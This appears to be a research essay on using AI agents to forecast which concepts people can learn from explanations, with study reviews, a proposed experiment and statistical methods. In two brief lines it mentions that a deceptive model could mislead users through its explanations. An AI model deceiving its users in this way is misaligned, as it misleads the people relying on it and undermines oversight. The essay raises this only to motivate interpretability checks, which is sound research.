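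Whether an explanation found by an agent can teach a person depends on the agent being able to work out what that person knows. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) compared language models with people as teachers on a task involving 20 graphs. Most models tended to teach well on the same graphs as people did. Some people seemed to reason about the learner's knowledge while others followed simple rules of thumb, and the models' choices looked less like rules of thumb than people's did. This is encouraging, though the task is much simpler than teaching someone an unfamiliar concept found inside a neural network.

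Conversation also makes it harder to use an agent as a proxy learner. If the teacher adapts to every reply, an agent and a person get different lessons, so there is no single explanation that worked for the agent and can be given to the person. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model end a conversation by writing a summary that other people could check. Researchers could also test that summary on new learners.

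Kim and colleagues would measure what a person has learned by comparing the person's judgements on new cases with the model's. When nobody can look up the right answer, they would measure practical results, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

An explanation given in a friendly conversation can still be false. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and that a deceptive model could mislead the user. For high-stakes uses, they recommend methods that inspect a model's internals. They also suggest combining these methods with conversation by altering the model's internals as it talks with the user and checking whether its explanations fit the changes.

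### Does it fit human time and memory?

Optimising a description for a language model can make it easier for people too. The coding agents often put strict limits on length, such as allowing a decision tree only four endpoints. GPT-4o answered just 24% of questions correctly when 12 features all affected the prediction, and most people would also struggle with models that complicated.

But a description short enough for a language model may be too long for a person. Another of the new models, SmartAdditive, describes some features with a table of ranges and corrections, each to four decimal places. Even with the table at hand, a person would take far longer than GPT-4o to use it.

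Researchers sometimes measure an explanation's length instead of testing people. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) wanted chess strategies that fit the way players think. They found no clear way to measure this, so they proposed measures such as the strategy's size and left tests with players to future work. A better check would be to give people a realistic amount of time with an explanation, take it away and then test them.

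### Will the person adopt it, and will the learning last?

A language model generally follows the advice in its prompt, but a person may understand advice and still ignore it, especially if it seems wrong, like the chess sacrifice that a grandmaster called "not natural". Researchers can measure how often people use what they have been taught by making its use optional.

People can also apply a lesson too widely. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned patterns in a language model's mistakes, then predicted which questions it would get wrong. Teaching helped in some subjects, but average accuracy fell in four. In machine learning, the number of questions people expected the model to get right fell from seven to two. An average over all subjects could hide this, so researchers should report results separately for cases the lesson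 covers and cases it doesn't. To check whether the learning lasts, they need to test people again days or weeks later.

### Advice from a model that learns video games

The games that Colas and colleagues used consist of coloured squares, and players have to discover the rules. Of the 120 people in the study, 40 learned from experience alone, 40 also got advice written by an earlier human player, and 40 got advice written by an AI model. Each person played five of the ten games.

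The model keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a small program. It favours simple rules that fit what has happened in the game and any advice it has received. After playing, it uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to turn its best candidate into advice.

The researchers scored learning from 0 to 1, based on how many levels people completed and how quickly. Compared with experience alone, the model's advice raised the score by 0.15 and human advice by 0.12. The difference between the two kinds of advice wasn't statistically significant.

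This supports the premises that people can understand a machine's terms and will act on its advice, at least when the terms are as simple as "touching green objects will kill you". Because the advice stayed available during play, this doesn't show whether people would remember it. Advice helped people least in games that need quick reactions, since knowing what to do is only part of the skill.

In the study, human-written messages that helped people more also tended to help the model more, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.24, depending on the measure. The true relationship may be stronger, because each person got advice from just one earlier player and differences in skill add a lot of noise. But some disagreement is to be expected, because people's messages included analogies and general tips, such as taking time to look for safe patterns. People could readily use these, but they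 were harder for the model to interpret, so an agent like this one would underestimate how much such advice helps people.

### A machine's strategy passed down five generations

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2025) tested whether people would keep using a machine's strategy after the machine was gone. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of linked nodes, and each link they followed raised or lowered their score. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400. This could earn up to 2,650 points, compared with at most 2,000 for avoiding losses.

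The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were neural networks that had learned the best strategy through practice. Each player in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, watched that player solve four networks, copied the moves and then tried each network alone.

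In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned the strategy in all 15 populations with machines, and it survived to the last generation in 9 of them. On average, people in the populations with machines scored 405 points more in the generation that learned directly from machines, and 229 more in the last generation.

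The result is good evidence that people will choose to learn from a machine when they can see that it scores well. Participants could see the average scores of the players they might learn from, but not which ones were machines, and 90% of those who could choose a machine did so. An explanation of a language model's internal feature rarely comes with such an obvious sign that learning it will help.

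The experiment is also evidence of transfer, because every network was new to the participant, and it shows that people can learn a strategy like this quickly. But the median session took under 14 minutes, so the strategy's survival depended on people teaching one another, and nobody had to remember it for long. The researchers had also used pilot experiments to find a suitable level of difficulty, since people discovered simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves.

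The experiment provides little evidence about explanations in words. Participants learned from the machines' moves, not from a description that could be false or use unfamiliar terms. When the researchers asked them to describe their strategy, only about 30% to 50% of people in the populations with machines mentioned accepting losses.

### Experts' knowledge put into words

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole inference, because the researchers gave a language model and people the same kinds of guidance on how to reply when a child makes a mistake in maths. GPT-4o read 320 tutoring conversations, each with a reply from a novice and one from an expert, and wrote out the steps that experts seem to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step framework that an earlier team developed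 by interviewing four expert tutors.

In the first study, GPT-4o used the guidance to reply to pupils' mistakes. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths read the guidance and three worked examples, then replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o graded all the replies out of ten. The table shows how much the scores improved compared with having no guidance.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's improvement | Novices' improvement |
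|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's steps, based on conversations | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| The same, but limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The same guidance worked best for both GPT-4o and novices, and it beat the experts' own framework in both cases. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o would have picked the right guidance for people. The order of the other three is much less informative, because novices did about equally well with all of them.

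It is less clear what the novices learned. Compared with the experts' framework, GPT-4o's best guidance made their replies significantly more caring but not significantly more useful. The second step in that guidance is to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". This step is easy to follow and doesn't require understanding the student's mistake.

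GPT-4o's grading is also weaker for usefulness, the quality that matters most here. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.54 for usefulness, compared with 0.79 for caring. No children read the replies, so the study can't show whether the guidance would help pupils learn.

The experiment supports the premises that people can understand guidance written by a language model and apply it within a single session. It probably overstates how readily they would adopt it, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't tell which steps they had been shown or who copied the steps instead of writing a reply. Of the 100 people recruited for each condition, they kept 99 in the group without guidance but only 85 to 94 in each of the others, so the results leave out some of those who paid least attention to the guidance. The researchers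 also didn't test the novices again later, so we don't know whether they would still write better replies after a week.

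## What experiment would compare agents and people on the same concepts?

A good test would give agents and people the same lessons, compare how much each learned, and include concepts that the agents had failed to learn. No study seems to have done all of this, though several have done part of it.

### The closest existing comparisons

In *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 practised 30 topics in tutoring software that 192 people had already used. The software marked each answer, and the marked answers stayed in the model's input as examples. On average, the models' error rates changed with practice much like people's. But the published curves combine all 30 topics, so they don't show whether models and people struggled with the same ones. The researchers also doubt that the models learned any new maths, and suspect that the examples mainly showed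 them where to enter answers and in what order.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* also gave models and people identical problems, but had them act as teachers. For each of 20 graphs, they watched a simulated learner take a route and then chose one link to reveal. Seven models did well and badly on much the same graphs as people, with correlations of about 0.76 to 0.89. Two others had correlations of about 0.46 to 0.56, and two had no significant correlation.

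A second experiment added training. In one version, teachers first marked three links that the learner probably didn't know. In an earlier study, this had improved people's teaching even after they stopped marking links. The models also marked sensible links, but their teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Many models already taught close to optimally, so they had little room to improve. Still, the result suggests that models and people can find the same problems hard but respond differently to the same training.

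*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and agents learn 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. After a rule first took effect, people took an average of 91 actions to recognise it, while agents with supporting software took 24. Of the actions people took to gather information, 41% explored something unfamiliar without a hypothesis, compared with 11% for agents. These differences might help explain why forecasts of human learning based on agents would fail. But the human data include only completed games, so they can't show which games people fail to learn, and the best agents now complete nearly all the games.

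### The proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are suggestions unless they come from a named study.

The experiment uses 60 concepts, 30 from each of two domains. The first domain is rules about sets of objects, as in the "wudsy" task, where the right answer is always certain. The second is features found inside a language model, where a text belongs to the concept if the feature responds strongly to it. These features are closer to what interpretability researchers want to teach, and agreement between agents and people on artificial rules may not carry over to them. In both domains, learners decide whether each case belongs to the concept. Half of the cases in every test do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

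To choose the concepts, researchers first teach the agents about 150 candidates from each domain. They exclude any that the agents could apply before the lesson, because a gain of zero on those wouldn't mean the agents had failed to learn. They divide the rest into thirds by the agents' gains and draw ten concepts at random from each third in each domain.

That puts 20 concepts from the bottom third into the human experiment, which is the most important choice in the design. If people learn eight of those 20, filtering out the bottom third would discard many concepts that people could use, a mistake the AlphaZero study couldn't detect.

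Some concepts will fall in the bottom third only because the agents had an unlucky run. The agents therefore learn the 60 chosen concepts again from scratch, and only these new scores are used as the forecast.

For each concept, 30 people get the teaching material and 30 get control examples. That makes 3,600 lessons, or 900 people with four concepts each. Everyone gets two concepts from each domain, one with the teaching material and one with control examples. Each person therefore contributes to both sides of the comparison, so a few very quick learners can't distort it much.

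Thirty people per group is a compromise. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

$$25\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{30}} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}.$$

This is too imprecise to separate two concepts of similar difficulty. But it will usually distinguish a concept on which people gain 35 points from one on which they gain 5, and the comparison with agents uses all 60 concepts.

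A computer assigns the concepts, the conditions and their order at random, so that keener people don't end up with the easier concepts or the real lessons. Each person's four concepts should also have little in common, or what they learn in the first lesson will help them in the second. Researchers could adapt the similarity check described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which two games were too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

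### What happens in a session

| Stage | People | Agents | Minutes per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | See four labelled examples, then sort 12 new cases | The same | 2 |
| Lesson | Study the teaching material or the control | Get the same material in their input | 4 |
| Test | Sort 20 new cases without the material | Sort the same cases with the material still in their input | 3 |
| Transfer test | Sort 10 cases of a different kind | The same | 2 |
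| Delayed test | Sort 20 more cases a week later | Sort the same cases using only a short note written after the lesson | 3 |

The first session takes about 50 minutes with instructions, and the delayed test takes another 12.

The four labelled examples before the pretest help detect whether an agent recognises a concept it already knows. If they are enough for an agent to realise that "dax" means prime, it will do well on the pretest, and that success won't be attributed to the lesson.

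Renaming features is a second safeguard. In the first domain, invented words replace the names of colours, shapes and sizes. Agents and people both get this version, since strange words can make a task harder for people too. The agents also try a version with ordinary names, and a much higher score on that version would suggest that they rely on familiar patterns. In the second domain, renaming the words in a text would change what the feature responds to, so researchers can instead use texts written after the models' training ended and give each concept a meaningless code. ARC-AGI-3 similarly identifies its games by four-character codes because the real names might hint at the rules.

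Every test uses cases that the learner hasn't met, including some near misses. If a feature responds to apologies, for example, the test should include polite texts that don't apologise. Otherwise a learner could score well just by recognising politeness. The transfer test uses a different kind of case, so a learner who saw the concept in emails might have to find it in dialogue from plays.

Teachers usually care about transfer and memory, but researchers seldom test them. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language-model tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found much less evidence on human learning gains than on teaching quality, with especially little on transfer and delayed retention. The delayed test is awkward for agents because they don't forget over a week. Clearing an agent's input and returning only a short note is a crude substitute for forgetting,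 so a poor match between agents and people on this test would be hard to interpret.

The agents should come from at least four model families, because models from one company may share blind spots. Each model learns each concept 30 times from the same material people get, in a single pass, without code tools and with a fixed limit on reasoning. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) warns that simulated responses depend on prompt wording, the order of options and the answer format. Researchers should therefore choose several wordings in advance and average the results, as Kenny and colleagues recommend. If they tried different prompts after seeing the human results, they could probably find one that matched by luck.

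For the same reason, they publish the agents' forecasts before they have any human data. A public, dated file would contain the predicted gain for each of the 60 concepts, their ranking, the concepts the agents would screen out, and the exact models and prompts. It should also contain a forecast that uses no agent, such as a ranking by the length of each concept's description, because there is little reason to run agents if description length predicts people's gains equally well.

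### Placebo explanations

The control group needs its own material to study. People who get a lesson spend more time on the task and see more cases, and they may try harder because someone seems to be helping them. The control material has as many examples as the real lesson, drawn from the same domain but without labels. It also has a placebo explanation, which is about as long as the real one and sounds relevant but contains no useful information. An example would be "Cases belong together when they share the important property."

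*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used placebo explanations to test how well people learn two chess tactics. A fork attacks two pieces at once, and a pin stops a piece from moving because a more valuable one stands behind it. Online participants solved up to ten practice puzzles, then up to five test puzzles without help. When they made a mistake in practice, the program recommended the right move.

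One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the program had just recommended it. The third got an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. They scored each puzzle by

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}.$$

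A player who solves a puzzle with the minimum of two moves scores 0.129 by taking 30 seconds and 0.102 by taking 48.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

The placebo group did best in practice but worst on the test, so a researcher who looked only at practice would have concluded that empty explanations work. On the test, the informative group did significantly better than the placebo group but not significantly better than the group without explanations.

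This is odd, since the placebo contained nothing to learn. Shymanski and colleagues point out that the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which slowed down and perhaps annoyed both groups that got one. The group without explanations wasn't interrupted. Comparing the informative group with the placebo group removes this difference, which is the main argument for using a placebo.

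The groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or in how they rated the explanations. This fits with the 97 user studies that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. They found that explanations tend to make people feel they understand an AI system better, but have mixed effects on measured understanding.

The chess result needs a replication. The researchers dropped attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of 371 test attempts, by 70 people. They dropped a similar share in each group, but many of the dropped attempts were probably by people who hadn't learned the tactic. The analysis also seems to treat attempts as independent, although each person contributed about three, so the differences may be less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

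Agents should get the placebo lesson too. It gives them nothing to learn, so if their scores rise, the extra text must be changing how they handle the task. Researchers would then have to subtract that increase from the gain after the real lesson.

### Is the best explanation for agents also the best for people?

The main experiment has only one lesson per concept, so it can't answer this. A variant could teach 12 of the concepts in five ways each: a one-sentence rule, a set of chosen examples, a short explanation by a human teacher, an explanation that a coding agent has optimised for other agents, and a placebo. With 30 people for each combination of concept and method, this would need 1,800 lessons, or 450 people learning four concepts each.

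The important result is how much less people gain when researchers choose the teaching material that helps agents most. For example, agents might gain most from the optimised explanation, while people gain 15 points from it and 27 from the chosen examples. Choosing the explanation would then leave people 12 points worse off.

With 30 people per combination, the experiment would usually detect a difference between two explanations of one concept only if the difference was at least about 18 points. Over all 12 concepts, each kind of explanation has 360 learners, and the detectable difference falls to about five points. The variant is therefore a much better test of whether agents favour the wrong kind of explanation in general than of their choice for any one concept.

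The best explanation may also depend on the person. In exploratory results from *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, brief expert explanations helped people with higher pretest scores. Language models wrote longer, better structured explanations, which AI judges rated highly because the judging criteria didn't penalise complexity. Researchers should therefore include both short and long explanations and report results separately for people with high and low pretest scores. Agents might predict which explanation works best for one group but not the other.

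### Which limits make an agent forecast better?

A second variant reuses the human results and changes only the agents, so it needs no new participants. One version of each agent has no restrictions. Others reason only briefly, lose access to earlier examples, or simulate a class of weak and strong students. Another is fine-tuned on human results for a separate set of concepts. All versions learn the same 60 concepts, and researchers check which version's gains best match people's.

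With this many versions, one will probably look good by chance. Researchers should pick the best version using 30 of the concepts and report how well it does on the other 30.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, 2026) give a reason to expect that the right limits depend on the learner. They fine-tuned a chess network on 256 million positions from online games, including the players' ratings, to estimate how well a player of a given strength will do after each possible move. An engine's best move may be a poor recommendation for a weak player who can't follow it up, so their system recommends the move that should work best for that player.

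In 600 games played by 20 people, these recommendations significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill players, they did about as well as the engine's recommendations. The study measured assisted play rather than learning, but it suggests that a limited agent might predict learning well for beginners and offer little advantage for experts. The variant should therefore compare each version of the agent with stronger and weaker learners separately.

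### What would be difficult

The design works only for concepts that ordinary people could learn in a few minutes. Many concepts from AI systems may require expertise, and researchers could not recruit 900 chess grandmasters or protein chemists. With 20 experts, they could test each person many times, as Narayanan and colleagues did with about 30 games per player. But if each expert learned eight concepts, there would be only 160 lessons. That is enough for perhaps eight concepts with ten experts in each group, which is too few concepts to estimate rank agreement well.

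People also get tired or give up. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions in San Francisco that paid each participant about $130, plus $5 per game won. At that base rate, 900 people would cost $117,000. Online participants at $15 an hour would cost about $14,000 before fees, but they are harder to supervise.

Researchers need to decide beforehand how to count people who quit. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who gave up on a game couldn't go on to the remaining ones, and the analysis left out unfinished games. This makes sense for studying how people succeed, but in a study of learnability it would remove many of the failures and make hard concepts look easier. Anyone who starts a lesson should therefore stay in the results, with unanswered test cases counted as guesses. The delayed test is more vulnerable to this bias,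 because people who found the concepts frustrating may be less likely to come back.

The amount of time people get also affects the results. *VISTA* (2026) lists the human scores that several game benchmarks use for comparison. On one benchmark, people had two minutes per game, while on ARC-AGI-3 they had up to 30 minutes. People may easily learn some concepts in 20 minutes that they can't learn in two.

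An hour is also too short to study learning that takes weeks. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* describes an analysis of 1.3 million student interactions, which found that students master new concepts through repeated practice. *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited* (Lee et al., 2026) reanalysed 26 of the datasets and found that estimates of how fast students learn depend on how much of their practice the analysis includes. The order of difficulty after one short lesson could therefore differ from the order after a month. To check, researchers could give 60 people short lessons on six of the concepts over several weeks and see whether the order changes.

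A company can update an agent's model while the experiment is running. Kenny and colleagues included five models with public weights, which can't change, alongside nine commercial ones. The proposed experiment should also include both kinds, finish all the agent runs within a few days, and save every answer. Repeating a sample of the runs when the human study ends would show whether the commercial models had changed.

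The software around a model can also affect its score. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness, which is software that gives a model things like memory, tools and strategies. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. Researchers therefore can't assume that the same model would give the same forecast with a different harness.

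Very capable agents may also learn every candidate concept, which would leave no failures in the bottom third. In that case, researchers could give the agents fewer examples or rank concepts by how many examples the agents need.

### A cheaper first step

Before paying 900 people, researchers could test agents on concepts that people have already tried to learn. The "wudsy" results are one option. Another is the data from *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), in which 389 people tried to learn rules that turn one list of numbers into another. Rule and colleagues chose the 100 rules to vary widely in difficulty, without too many that everyone or no one could learn.

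One of the easier rules repeats each number, so [9, 2] becomes [9, 9, 2, 2]. Nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A much harder rule outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. It turns [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] into [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]. About half of the participants never worked it out, and the others usually needed three to five examples.

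Researchers could give several agents the same examples one at a time, up to the human limit of 11, and record how many they need for each rule. With four models and 30 runs each, this would take at most 132,000 short answers. They would then compare the agents' order of difficulty with people's. Because the rules have been public since 2024, researchers should also test the agents on new lists for each rule. If the agents do much better on the original lists, those lists were probably in their training data.

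Data from games are also available but are less suitable for ranking. ARC Prize Foundation has released 342 human attempts at 25 games. People won 145, or 42%, ranging from 10 wins in 10 attempts at one game to 2 in 14 at another. Most games have only 10 to 15 attempts, so a game that half of all people could win might easily show a success rate of 35% or 65%. The foundation also revised or excluded games that were too hard for people, which removed many of the failures needed to test screening.

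Weitekamp and colleagues already have results for both models and people on their 30 tutoring topics, so they could calculate how closely the two agree across topics without running a new experiment. But each topic has only about three to ten problems, and many of the people may have already known some of the material.

None of these datasets can show whether agents forecast what people learn from an explanation or remember a week later. But if agents can't rank the 100 list rules better than the length of each rule's description does, it would be sensible to find out why before paying for the full experiment.

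## How should agreement between agents and people be measured?

The best measure depends on what researchers want the agents to predict. To find out whether agents and people find the same concepts hard, researchers can correlate the agents' learning gains with people's. If they want to use agents to filter concepts, they need to know how many of the concepts that people can learn would pass the filter. On either measure, noise and the choice of concepts can make the same agents look much better or worse at predicting human learning than they are.

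### Count the concepts, not the people

In a correlation across concepts, each concept is one data point, which pairs the agents' average gain with people's. The proposed experiment with 900 people and 60 concepts therefore has a sample size of 60. Recruiting more people would make each point more accurate but wouldn't add any points.

To find the 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ concepts, researchers usually convert it to

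$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and convert the two results back. The table does this for an observed correlation of 0.59.

| Number of concepts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 13, as in the AlphaZero study | 0.05 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.29 to 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.39 to 0.73 |
| 112, as in the "wudsy" task | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.51 to 0.66 |

With very few items, even a perfect correlation is weak evidence that agents and people agree. In the dashboard study that Kenny and colleagues adapted, Qwen3.5 122B put all three dashboards in the same order as people, which gave a correlation of 1 with a 95% interval from −1 to 1.

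The sample size is the number of concepts, not the number of people, because researchers want to forecast results for concepts they haven't tested yet. Hullman and colleagues cite an argument from 1973 that the materials in an experiment are a sample too, because researchers want their conclusions to hold for other materials of the same type. For the same reason, near-duplicate concepts count for less. If the 60 concepts were 20 groups of three very similar rules, the real sample size would be closer to 20.

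Mixing different kinds of concept can also inflate the correlation. Suppose that agents and people both find features from a language model harder than rules about shapes, and that the averages for the two domains differ by two standard deviations. Even if agents and people don't agree at all about the order within either domain, the correlation over all the concepts will be 0.5. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation for each domain separately and accept the wider interval that comes with 30 concepts.

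### How noise weakens a correlation

Agents' and people's scores both contain luck, which makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of variation in a score that would recur if researchers repeated the measurement:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{agents}} \times R_{\text{people}}}.$$

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for agents and 0.6 for people, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.59. With 60 concepts, the 95% confidence interval around that estimate runs from 0.39 to 0.73, which excludes the true value.

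Reliability depends on how much the concepts differ as well as on how many people learn each one. In the proposed experiment, the standard error of people's gain on a concept is about 6.5 points. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 6.5^2} \approx 0.84.$$

If the concepts are more alike and the standard deviation is only 8 points, the reliability is 0.60. Choosing concepts that range from easy to nearly impossible is therefore a simple way to make the scores more reliable.

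The same formula can rule out noise as the cause of a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a language model's input changes its accuracy on individual questions. These changes were almost uncorrelated across models. On one set of exam-style questions, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, so the models did have trouble with different questions. A proxy study that finds a low correlation should include this calculation, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the agents predicted human learning poorly or the experiment was too noisy.

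### Splitting the human sample to find the ceiling

Researchers can estimate the reliability of people's scores without running a second experiment. They randomly split the people who learned each concept into two halves, calculate the average gain for each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across concepts. They repeat this with many random splits and average the correlations. In an experiment with a control group, each half needs its share of taught and untaught people.

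Each half has only half the people, so its averages are noisier than those of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full sample is

$$R = \frac{2h}{1+h}.$$

If the two halves correlate at 0.43, the full measure has a reliability of 0.60. A perfect forecast of people's true gains would then correlate with their measured gains at $\sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.77$. This is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any forecast can be expected to reach.

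*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often treat the reliability itself, rather than its square root, as the highest possible correlation. In the example above, someone who made this mistake would compare 0.59 with 0.60 instead of 0.77 and wrongly conclude that the agents were nearly perfect.

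The ceiling for the "wudsy" task needs the same correction. Average human scores on the two lists of examples correlated at 0.9, so a perfect forecast of a rule's difficulty would correlate with the scores on one list at about 0.95. The forecast would do better than a second group of people because their scores are also noisy.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a ceiling is useful. The system it describes estimates how safe people would feel on a street from a written description of a photo. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.262 with 3,669 ratings of 494 images by local people. The raters disagreed with each other so much that the highest correlation the system could have reached was 0.737. It reached slightly over a third of that ceiling, which is better than the raw correlation suggests but still poor.

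Human scores must be averaged over enough people to be reliable. In *SCRIBE* (2026), averages of eight people's ratings had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), data on the kinds of property that people associate with a word came from about 30 people per word and had a reliability of 0.91 for abstract words and 0.97 for concrete ones. Gains from a short lesson will probably be less reliable, since each one is a difference between two noisy scores.

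An estimated ceiling can also be too low, which makes agents look better than they are. Maier and colleagues studied four common ways of estimating the ceiling for brain recordings and found that existing methods underestimate it in various settings. One method underestimates it when people respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as learners presumably do.

Agents' scores need a reliability estimate too. Loo and colleagues ran each model only once on each list of examples, so nobody knows how much its scores on the 112 rules would change in a second run. Fine-tuned agents' scores may vary a lot from one training run to the next. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured how much language models improved on individual problems after reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards good answers. Consistent differences between problems across runs made up only 28% or 36%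 of the variation in a single run's gains, depending on the setting. Chance in the final test accounted for 5% to 7%, so most of the variation came from the training run, and testing the same trained model again would not remove it.

For $k$ runs that each have a reliability of $s$, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula is

$$R = \frac{ks}{1+(k-1)s}.$$

With these figures, researchers would need about 16 to 23 separate training runs to reach a reliability of 0.9.

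Once researchers have both reliabilities, they can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by $\sqrt{R_{\text{agents}} \times R_{\text{people}}}$. This turns 0.59 back into 0.80, but it also widens the interval from 0.39–0.73 to 0.53–1.00. A corrected correlation of 0.80 from a single small experiment is therefore compatible with agents being either mediocre predictors of human learning or perfect ones, and researchers should always report the uncorrected figure beside it.

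Adding concepts can be more useful than adding people. With the same 3,600 lessons, researchers could teach 120 concepts to half as many people each. The human score for each concept would be noisier, but if the true gains had a standard deviation of 15 points, the corrected interval would still narrow slightly, from 0.62–0.93 to 0.65–0.91. Researchers would also have twice as many concepts for testing a filter.

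### What happens if people see only the concepts that agents learned

If researchers teach people only the concepts on which agents did well, the agents' scores will all be similar, and their correlation with people's scores will shrink even if the relationship between agent and human learning hasn't changed.

Suppose that the correlation over all candidate concepts is 0.6. The agents' scores then explain 36% of the variation in people's scores, and other things explain the remaining 64%. Now suppose that researchers keep only high-scoring concepts, which cuts the standard deviation of the agents' scores to 40% of what it was. The variation that the agents explain falls to 0.4², or 16%, of its old size, which is 0.058 on a scale where the original total was 1. The other 0.64 is still there. The agents now explain only 0.058 out of 0.698, or about 8%, and the correlation is the square root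 of that, 0.29. In general, if the standard deviation falls to a fraction $u$ of its old value,

$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}.$$

If the agents' scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top tenth of the concepts has almost exactly this effect. That filter is mild compared with the AlphaZero study's, which removed 97.6% of the concepts before any grandmaster saw them.

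Researchers can make the opposite mistake by testing only extremes. If they kept only the top and bottom tenths, the same correlation of 0.6 would rise to about 0.80. Parkinson and colleagues used a similar set for one of their benchmarks, with 99 images from the safest and least safe ends of a ranking. Such a set is fine for comparing two systems, but its scores will overstate agreement on ordinary cases. The proposed experiment avoids both problems by drawing equal numbers of concepts at random from the top, middle and bottom thirds.

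People's scores can also have too little spread. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) had two language models write multiple-choice questions for data science courses and label each one easy, medium or hard. The labels correlated at just 0.06 with how often students got the questions wrong. But students made no mistakes on about 70% of the questions, so there was little variation in difficulty to predict.

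This doesn't explain the labels' low correlation. If the three labels were equally common and as accurate as possible, their correlation with a ranking in which 70% of the questions are tied would still be about 0.79. Noise must have lowered the figure further, because each question had only about 25 answers, but it would take a lot of noise to reduce a good forecast's correlation to 0.06.

### When is a filter worth having?

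Suppose people could learn 40 of 200 concepts, and a filter based on agents' results keeps 80% of those 40 and rejects 70% of the other 160.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can learn it | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| People can't learn it | 48 | 112 | 160 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Researchers who test the 80 remaining concepts on people will find 32 that people can learn, compared with about 16 if they had picked 80 at random. The filter doubles the number of learnable concepts they find, but people still can't learn most of the concepts it keeps.

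Compared with testing all 200 concepts on people, the filter saves 120 tests but loses eight good concepts, or one for every 15 tests saved. Testing a concept costs roughly $230 with the online participants in the proposed experiment, so the filter is worth using if finding another good concept is worth less than about $3,500, the cost of 15 tests. That makes it a good choice for a researcher who needs a few good examples for a course, but probably not for someone who wants a complete list of the features that make a model deceive its users.

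The eight lost concepts will also probably not be random. They will tend to be the kind that agents are bad at, such as "same color as another object" in the "wudsy" task, so a whole type of concept could disappear. Testing a few of the rejected concepts on people would be only a weak check. If researchers tested 20 of the 120, they would have a 22% chance of finding none of the eight.

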